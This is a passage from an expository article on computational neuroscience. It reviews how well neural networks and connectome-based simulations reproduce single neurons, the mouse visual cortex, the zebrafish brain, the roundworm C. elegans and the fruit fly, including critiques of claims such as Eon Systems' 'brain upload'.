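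### A network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how big a neural network must be to reproduce the output of Hay's model. They ran the model in six-second simulations while random spikes arrived across its dendrites, about as many as 10,000 synapses would deliver. The network received the same spikes through 1,278 input channels. For each millisecond, it had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

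The researchers first trained a network on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One hidden unit was enough. For Hay's model they needed seven layers of 128 units each, in a convolutional network whose filters run along time instead of across a picture. The version they published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives the requirement as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, equates this to 600 to 900 artificial units for one biological neuron.

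On inputs it had not trained on, the network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. If you pick at random one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network will give the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1 percent of the time.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the cell fired only about once a second. Beniaguev and colleagues set the network's threshold so that it gave a false alarm in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without a spike. With about 999 spikeless milliseconds for every spike, this comes to about two false alarms per real spike. Some of these false alarms may be real spikes that the network predicted a millisecond early or late, which counts as an error even though it might make little difference to the next cell.

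Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only if the sending neuron has released its neurotransmitter and the local voltage is already raised. A synapse therefore has more effect when its neighbours on the same branch are active, and a network that only adds up the inputs will get the cell's output wrong. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units matched it as well as seven layers had matched the full version.

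They also tested a network under a mild distribution shift. The network, which had four hidden units, learned how one dendritic branch with nine synapses responds to random input. The researchers then activated the synapses one after another, exactly five milliseconds apart, a pattern that random input almost never produces. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had devised specifically for these sequences.

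### The same neuron with 8,000 parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that a much smaller network might do as well, and that their training might simply have failed to find it. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. Their ELM neuron has a set of memory units that each forget at their own rate. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which builds larger networks out of ELM neurons, gives a simple form of the rule:

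*m*ₜ = λ*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*F*(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁), with λ = e^(−Δ*t*/τ)

Now *m* is the content of the memory units, *s* is the input from the synapses, *F* is a small neural network and τ sets how long a unit retains its value. A unit with a τ of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 percent of its old value after one millisecond and 37 percent after 25.

The convolutional network had about 10 million parameters. The ELM neuron predicted spikes as well with about 50,000, and a version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, much as a dendritic branch does, needed only 8,000. Both versions of the ELM neuron also predicted the voltage better. The convolutional network has no memory, so every millisecond it must recompute the cell's state from recent inputs, while the ELM neuron keeps that state from one millisecond to the next. The popular claim that one neuron equals a deep network of five to eight layers therefore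 depends partly on the use of a convolutional network. A neuron still does more than add up its inputs, since the ELM neuron needed around 20 memory units and did much worse without the hidden layer in *F*.

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needed its own 8,000 parameters, a brain model would have about 7 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or 4,000 times as many as GPT-3. With 10 million per neuron, it would have about five million times as many as GPT-3.

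### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the method into a measuring instrument. They trained the same three-layer network on models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons and compared how badly it did. If *A* is the network's score for spikes, their complexity index is

log₁₀(1000(1 − *A*)) / 2

which is 0 for a score of 0.999 and 1 for a score of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22, so the network's shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for the human cells. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the version that appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, lists every cell. The simplest human neuron, at 0.31, is well above the most complex rat neuron, at 0.25.

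The total area of a cell's dendrites accounted for 74 percent of the differences in the index. Human NMDA receptors also respond more steeply to voltage in these models. When the researchers gave all the cells rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank but remained.

The finding is a long way from explaining human thought, though Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a step towards that. The index measures how hard a cell is for one network to imitate, and the ELM neuron showed how much that can depend on the network. A cell that is hard to imitate also may not be doing anything useful with its complexity. Even the hardest human cell got a score of 0.993, which is more telling about whether networks can reproduce neurons.

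### From simulated cells to living ones

In all of these studies, the network imitated another computer model. This gave the researchers as much noise-free data as they wanted, but it tested only whether a network can learn that model's equations, which may not describe the cell accurately.

Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, measured both steps. They started from recordings of 37 inhibitory neurons of three types from the human temporal lobe. For each neuron, a search program had found dozens of detailed simulations that roughly reproduced how the cell responded to injected current. The team then trained one network per cell type to imitate these simulations.

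| Type of neuron | Voltage error, network against simulation | Voltage error, simulation against living cell | Spike-count error, network against simulation | Spike-count error, simulation against living cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin | 1.7% | 13.0% | 19% | 43% |
| Somatostatin | 1.9% | 15.4% | 12% | 35% |
| VIP | 2.7% | 24.5% | 18% | 50% |

The network's errors are much smaller than those of the simulations, so most of the mismatch with real neurons comes from the simulations. The network is also faster, producing 10,000 responses in about ten seconds on a workstation where the simulator took about ten hours.

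The comparison with living cells is rough because the team had only one or two recordings per cell to compare with each family of simulations, and because living cells respond inconsistently. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski found that when they repeatedly gave a rat neuron the same constant current, the timing of its spikes drifted from one trial to the next. When they used a fluctuating current, which is more like what a neuron receives in the brain, the spikes recurred to within about a millisecond. Tests with constant current, like those of Ghafourpour and colleagues, may therefore make a neuron look less predictable than it is in the brain.

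The network was much less accurate on cells it had not been trained on. When the team left two parvalbumin neurons out of training, its error in the number of spikes rose to 53 percent, even though it received six measured features of each simulated cell. Its voltage error was 7.9 percent, only slightly below the 8.3 percent by which real cells of this type differ from one another.

Hodgkin-Huxley equations are also hard to fit directly to living tissue. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) reports Hodgkin-Huxley models of 198 cells in pieces of macaque retina. The models matched the size of the electrical signals better than their timing and width.

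### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A network can also learn directly from living neurons, without the equations. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, did this with recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice were genetically modified so that active neurons glowed, and a microscope imaged the glow six or seven times per second. The mice were awake with their heads fixed, and could run on a treadmill while they watched videos.

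The network predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil width and running speed. Most of the network is a shared "core" that turns the video into 512 features at each place in the picture. Each neuron has its own place in the picture and its own weights for combining the features there. The researchers trained the core on eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons and over 900 minutes of video. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the smaller parts around it.

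A neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same clip, so no model could predict every response exactly. Wang and colleagues averaged each neuron's responses over several showings and calculated the correlation between this average and the model's prediction. They then divided this correlation by its ceiling, which is the correlation expected for a perfect model given the noise left in the average. For example, if the correlation is 0.52 and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.65.

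With less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65. Networks trained only on data from that mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The team also tested the model on kinds of stimuli that were absent from all its training, including still images, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting striped patches. After 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse, the score for the striped patches was above 0.55. The other networks again needed more than an hour to match it.

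At these scores, the model leaves much of the variation unexplained. The square of a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation that a model captures, so a score of 0.65 means the model captures about 42 percent of what a perfect model could and misses 58 percent. A score of 0.55 means it misses about 70 percent. On 14 recordings from another mouse, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, so the model missed between 42 and 66 percent. Averaging over repeated showings also removes the differences between one showing and the next, so the score doesn't measure how well the model explains them.

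The model did better at describing what individual neurons respond to. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle. For the 11 percent of neurons most selective for angle, the angle found in the model typically differed by only 4 degrees from the one found in the mouse.

In a later and larger study, *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on 150 billion tokens of neural data to measure how performance changes with scale.

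### Forecasting the brain of a larval zebrafish

Wang's team recorded only a small part of the mouse's brain. A zebrafish larva is transparent, and according to *ZAPBench* (2025) it is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record nearly the whole brain cell by cell. *ZAPBench* is a public benchmark for forecasting this activity. It uses about two hours of recordings from around 70,000 neurons in one fish, which experienced nine sets of conditions with its head fixed and its tail free.

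One of the models for this test, by Alexander Immer and colleagues, works on the raw video of the glowing brain without first picking out the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when the researchers held back one set of conditions entirely, the model was better at predicting the next image, about a second ahead, than at making longer forecasts. They think the main obstacle is how much data such models need.

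*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that forecasts the probability that each neuron will fire, given what the fish senses. On a fish that was not in the training data, the average error was below 0.02, and the forecasts stayed stable when the model ran on its own predictions. The error figure means little by itself, because if neurons fire in only 1 percent of the time steps, a model that always predicts no firing has an average error of 0.01. The stability is more interesting, though a stable forecast can still be wrong.

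In 2026, researchers turned to what the fish have in common and how their brains produce the activity. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) combines recordings from different individuals in one model. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish, so researchers know the true mechanism and can check whether a method has found it.

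### What a good prediction leaves out

None of these models could replace the brain it describes. The mouse model needs eye movements, pupil size and running speed recorded from a real mouse, and its output doesn't control a body. Immer's model has no body or environment either. A brain's output changes what it senses next, so a model running by itself would have to reproduce that whole loop accurately.

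A forecasting model can feed its predictions back in as input, but its accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to its accuracy over many steps. The glow of an active neuron fades more slowly than its spike, so a model that repeats the last image will often be nearly right about the next one, but it will still be predicting the same image a minute later. Hemmer and colleagues had the same problem when they minimised the next-step error on chaotic systems.

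The models also don't learn as brains do. Once the digital mouse's weights are fixed, watching a video doesn't change how it responds to later ones. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a version of their network that might learn. Only the first layer, which represents the synapses, would change with experience. The deeper layers would stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell.

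A good prediction also does not show that a model has found the mechanism. Suppose neurons A and B both fire whenever neuron C does, and nobody has recorded C. A network can predict B very well from A, but stimulating A will have no effect on B. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compares eight digital twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex, trained on the same data for the same purpose but with different designs. Their internal representations of the visual world differed in ways that their prediction accuracy did not show.

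Still, the models do capture some of the biology. A simple classifier used the weights that Wang's model gave each neuron to sort the cells into 11 anatomical types, and it was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance, although the model had never been given anatomical data. In a companion study, the same weights helped predict which neurons were connected by synapses, beyond what their physical closeness could explain.

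### Can finite data be enough?

Half an hour of recordings was enough to adapt a model to a new mouse, and the model could then predict responses to kinds of pictures it had never trained on. The claim that "brain dynamics cannot be modelled from finite data" is therefore false if it means that no finite recording allows useful predictions about new situations. Training also found weights that worked, which the universal approximation theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

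Landgrebe and Smith can accept this, because they allow for partial models. They could also point out that a mouse with its head fixed in front of a screen has few chances to behave unpredictably. Wang and colleagues describe their model as covering only parts of the visual system during passive viewing. Perhaps no recording will ever supply the missing 58 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that their model's accuracy came mainly from the larger amount of data, and their design had already beaten the previous best model by 25 to 46 percent on the same recordings. These results suggest that the method hasn't yet reached its limit, though that limit could still be well below a perfect score.

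The stronger version of the objection is that the brain changes over time. When the same neuron appeared in more than one recording session, the model gave it similar weights each time, so its role was stable at least between those sessions. But over months, a mouse learns things that no earlier recording contains. More hours of video would not show how experience changes the synapses, so researchers would have to run experiments in which the animal is learning.

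## Simulating the roundworm from its wiring diagram

Brain emulation starts from anatomy rather than the recordings of brain activity used to train the mouse and zebrafish networks. The simplest animal to try it on is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can name each one because the same cells appear in the same places in every worm. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a map of the connections, traced from electron microscope pictures of thin slices of worm.

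Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that other biologists accept as reproducing the animal. The worm feeds, mates, flees and learns to associate smells with experiences, but Schons says the digital versions' behaviour is limited and often inaccurate. He imagines critics asking how anyone can hope to copy a bigger brain if nobody can yet copy this one.

Gaps in the map explain little of this. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the original map left out many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, but biologists now have about ten connectome datasets, including more complete ones for both sexes. Yet Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

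### What a connectome leaves out

The worm's connectome shows which neurons are connected by synapses and how many synapses connect each pair. It also shows gap junctions, tiny channels that let current flow directly between cells. Modellers need several other things to run a simulation.

Modellers need to know the strength of each connection. The number and size of the synapses are only a rough guide, because two synapses that look alike can behave differently. Modellers also need the sign, meaning whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell. *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the chemicals that the worm's neurons use, but a chemical's effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors. A neuron can also send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same cell. For example, the temperature-sensing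 neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases other molecules.

Each neuron also has its own electrical properties. Many worm neurons respond with smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, and the size and speed of these changes depend on ion channels that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Experience and neuromodulators also change how cells and synapses respond.

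Finally, some signals bypass the synapses. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could communicate this way. A matching peptide and receptor show only that a signal is possible, so researchers still have to check whether it occurs.

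### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a pulse of light, glow when active and carry coloured labels that identify them. They held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, activating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs passed neither this test nor a similar one for the absence of a connection.

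A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so synapse counts alone don't predict these responses. The researchers therefore built a simulation from the connectome and activated the same neurons in it. They based each connection's strength on its synapse count and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on gene activity, and they made common assumptions about timing.

Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly in the living worm. But over all pairs, the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair, even after the researchers rescaled them to fit as well as possible. Their *R*² was below 0, where 0 is the score for that guess and 1 is a perfect score. The researchers then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to match the measurements, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

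To test whether signals outside the synapses were responsible, the team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and based on the anatomy, three types of neuron should not respond to it. In normal worms these neurons responded strongly, while in the mutants the response was weaker or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only outside synapses, and expects there are more. Some of these signals arrived as fast as synaptic ones.

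The mutants' activity matched the anatomy better than normal worms' activity did, but the match was still poor, so neuropeptides can't be the only problem. Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at less than a seventh of the normal speed. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response, a discrepancy that doesn't depend on the simulation.

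Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the measured responses alone. It was better than the wiring-based one at predicting which neurons become active together in an unstimulated worm.

### The digital worms

OpenWorm, an international open-science project, was the first large attempt to simulate the whole animal. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe its modular design in *OpenWorm*. Researchers can replace one part as new data arrive. One module, c302, builds the nervous system using wiring from the connectome, and another, Sibernetic, simulates a soft body in fluid or gel. Nobody had measured most synapse strengths and ion channels, so modellers had to use generic values or adjust them by hand.

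OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* now includes newer measurements, the atlas by Randi and colleagues, as data for testing the project's models.

A Chinese team based more of its model, BAAIWorm, on measurements. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, modelled 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, using the connectome and data on the cells' shapes, ion channels and electrical responses. The resulting network had an accurate structure but unrealistic activity, so they adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections until the activity looked realistic.

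BAAIWorm's virtual body has 96 muscles and swims through simulated fluid towards food. Its senses send signals to the network, which drives the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* reports that altering the model's synapses changes how the worm moves, and that the worm's senses are still simplified. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the nervous system.

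The connectome doesn't include the strengths and signs of the connections, and Zhao and colleagues chose them to produce realistic activity. That activity is therefore weak evidence that the values are right. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence, since researchers have trained a network with a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk. A better test is whether the model can predict the result of an experiment not used to tune it.

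Later models move in this direction. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its developers activated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the atlas. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents a neural network that estimates a cell's Hodgkin-Huxley settings from electrical recordings. Its developer trained the network on simulated cells, then applied it to recordings of real neurons, covering nine of the worm's 302.

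### Same wiring, different activity

A network of two neurons is enough to show why these settings matter. Neuron A excites neuron B, B inhibits A, and A also receives a constant input of 1. Their activity changes at each step like this:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(1 − *B*ₜ)

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *hA*ₜ

The numbers *g* and *h* describe how strongly each cell responds to its input, and the wiring diagram doesn't contain them. Both cells start at 0, and *g* is 1.

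| Step | A, if *h* = 0.5 | B, if *h* = 0.5 | A, if *h* = 1 | B, if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |

With the same wiring, the activity settles at two thirds in A and one third in B if *h* is 0.5, but the cells repeat the same four steps forever if *h* is 1.

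Suppose somebody records only A. Its activity at step 1 equals *g*, and at step 3 it equals *g*(1 − *gh*). If the readings are 1 and 0.5, then *g* is 1 and *h* is 0.5, and the equations give B's activity at every step. This works only because the wiring is known. Otherwise a third cell might have caused the drop in A, and B might have been silent throughout.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found the same pattern in larger networks. In each test, they used one artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's wiring but not the settings of the teacher's individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fly circuits.

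Without recordings, many different settings are possible, and they can produce very different activity. When the student had recordings of a small number of neurons, it predicted the others well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity is a mixture of five patterns, a handful of recordings may be enough whether the network has 300 neurons or 3,000.

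This is encouraging for larger brains, where nobody can record every cell. But the students had the teachers' complete wiring, and their neurons followed the same kind of equations. A worm's connectome omits the neuropeptides. If a peptide from elsewhere had made neuron A less active in the example, the calculation would have attributed the effect to B and given the wrong value for *h*.

### Plans to measure the rest

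Biologists have recorded the activity of about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *Unified C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Datasets for Building Foundation Models* (2024) combines 11 such experiments that followed different procedures. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Körding argue that there is still too little data to model the whole worm. The data on activity, wiring and molecules also come from different animals, which makes them hard to combine.

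Edward Boyden, a neurotechnologist at MIT, and Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, want to collect all of these from the same worm, and to repeat this with many worms. Researchers would first activate some of the worm's neurons while recording the rest, as Randi and colleagues did. They would then preserve the animal and physically enlarge it with expansion microscopy, which makes small structures easier to see, so that they could map the synapses and the molecules in them. To test the resulting model, they would disable an ion channel in it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm whose genes they had edited to disable the same channel.

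Nobody could do all of this for every synapse in a large brain. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training a machine learning system to estimate the electrical properties of cells and synapses from molecular images. The system would need examples in which researchers had both imaged a piece of tissue and measured its responses, but no suitable collection exists yet. The paper suggests the retina and the worm as early tests. In the worm, researchers could check whether adding molecular data to the connectome improves predictions.

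They also list ways the plan could fail. Preserved tissue may not show how recent activity has changed a synapse, and the presence of a receptor doesn't prove that it works. Small errors in thousands of estimates might add up, and a system trained on one species may not work on another.

### Impossible or unmeasured?

Sceptics such as Landgrebe and Smith could cite the worm as evidence that nobody can model a living nervous system, even one that has only 302 neurons and has been completely mapped. Another explanation is that modellers lacked the measurements they needed. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's group, takes this view in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concluding that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

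The evidence so far favours Deng's reading. Before Randi and colleagues' study, researchers had activated neurons and measured the effects only in selected circuits, so anyone simulating the whole worm had to guess most of the settings. A simulation's failure with guessed settings is weak evidence of how it would perform with the right ones. When Randi and colleagues replaced the guesses with measurements, their predictions improved. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

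But one of the atlas's findings supports the sceptics' case. The same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial or worm to the next, and sometimes even the sign of the response changed. If the settings depend on the worm's internal state and history, modellers will need to know how each one changes, which a single measurement can't show. Landgrebe and Smith call this kind of variation context dependence. Still, responses from the same pair resembled each other more than they resembled those of other pairs, so each connection has some stable character to measure.

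Modellers might also blame every failure on another missing measurement. Kording and colleagues want researchers to agree on the tests before anyone announces results, and to judge models on interventions that were absent from the training data. If a model built from complete measurements of the same worms still couldn't predict the effect of silencing a neuron, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

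## Simulating the fruit fly's brain and body

Modellers of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* also don't know the strengths of most synapses or the electrical properties of most cells. Yet their simulations have correctly predicted the results of many experiments, while the simulation based on the worm's wiring did worse than guessing the average. The fly test was easier in one way, because it mostly checked whether a neuron responds, not how strongly. Fly modellers have also begun to connect simulated brains to simulated bodies, but the results are easy to misread.

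### One rule for every neuron

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, presented the FlyWire connectome, a map of one adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The first version took 33 person-years of proofreading, according to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

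A map of one fly's brain is useful for studying other flies, because its strong connections largely match those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells. The wiring of its principal neurons varies a lot from fly to fly.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a simulation. Every neuron follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule:

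20 d*v*/d*t* = −52 − *v* + *g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *t* is time in milliseconds and *g* is the input the neuron has recently received. Without input, the voltage leaks back to −52. If it rises above −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. For every synapse between the two cells, each arriving spike raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts if the sending cell is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the cell is inhibitory. This input then fades to 37 percent of its size in five milliseconds.

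Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, the rule leaves out ion channels and the shape of the spike. A spike arriving through one excitatory synapse raises the neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 such synapses at once, or if smaller inputs add up before they fade.

The synapse counts come from the connectome. A program predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and Shiu's team assumed that GABA and glutamate inhibit and that the others excite. They took the voltages and time constants from earlier fly models and recordings. They chose only the 0.275 themselves, setting it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

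### Predictions about feeding and grooming

The team tuned the model to make sugar activate MN9, so that response is not a prediction. But it does depend on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

To test the model, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, one type at a time, first in the model and then in living flies, using light. Eleven types made MN9 fire in the model, and ten of these made real flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also made real flies extend it. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87 percent, because few types have any effect. The ten correct predictions out of eleven are more impressive, since picking eleven types at random would produce one or two.

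Some of the model's predictions contradicted what biologists expected. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons, unlike bitter-sensing ones, would not block the response to strong sugar.

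The grooming circuit provided a separate test, because the team had not used it to tune the model. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger grooming. The first group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second has 78, but only the first activated it, both in the model and in recordings from living flies. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which would explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in flies.

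Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding the predictions about the 106 cell types, for which "no" was usually the right answer, 84 percent agreed.

The model's errors also suggest what it leaves out. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory cell. In the model, every neuron is silent until it receives input, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a neuropeptide-processing gene in Usnea cells, the effect was the same as silencing the cells, which suggests that Usnea works through signals the connectome doesn't show.

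The model also depends on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. If glutamate excites them instead, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model. By contrast, raising or lowering the 0.275 by 30 percent reduced the accuracy only to 88 or 85 percent.

### Training the unknown settings

Real neurons differ in their electrical settings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and used training to find settings for each cell type. Their model covers the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a reaction speed, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse. That leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million if the wiring were unknown.

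They used backpropagation to adjust these numbers until the model could detect motion in video clips. A small extra network, the decoder, translated the cells' activity into an estimate of the motion. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, but the decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so the simulated fly neurons had to do the comparing.

The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the models against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the ten best of the 50 trained models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it is known. They also predicted that the fly's motion detectors are the T4 and T5 cells, the two families biologists had already identified.

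Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the right wiring but random settings accurately predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark, but not which direction of motion it prefers. Models trained on the task with only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

The wiring and the task together did not fully determine how the cells in the models behaved. T4c cells in living flies prefer upward motion, but in the models some preferred upward motion, some preferred downward motion, and some had no preference. The average errors of these three groups of models on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The models with the correct preference did best, but by so little that the task alone is a weak guide to which models are right. Knowing the preference of T4c cells in living flies helped a lot. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only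 the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, those models also had the right light and dark preferences in two types of cell that feed into T4c.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to Futurism, and said that doing the same for a mouse is a question of scale. The announcement, which Human Progress reprinted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the accuracy of Shiu's brain model as 95 percent. That matches the result for the 106 cell types, but the published figure for all predictions is 91 percent.

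Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team combined team member Philip Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. For example, when virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, the brain model calculates which other neurons respond.

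To move the body, the team reads a few of the fly's more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Two types control steering in the virtual fly, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then determine how the legs move.

The connectome helps determine whether the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the trained controllers produce its gait. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but much of the video's realism comes from the leg movements, which the connectome doesn't produce. The model also includes a simulated visual system, based on Lappalainen's, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little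 influence on what the fly does. Eon says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the leaders of the visual system study, says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He adds that without more details of how Eon built its fly, nobody can tell whether it is more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

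### Fly brains playing video games

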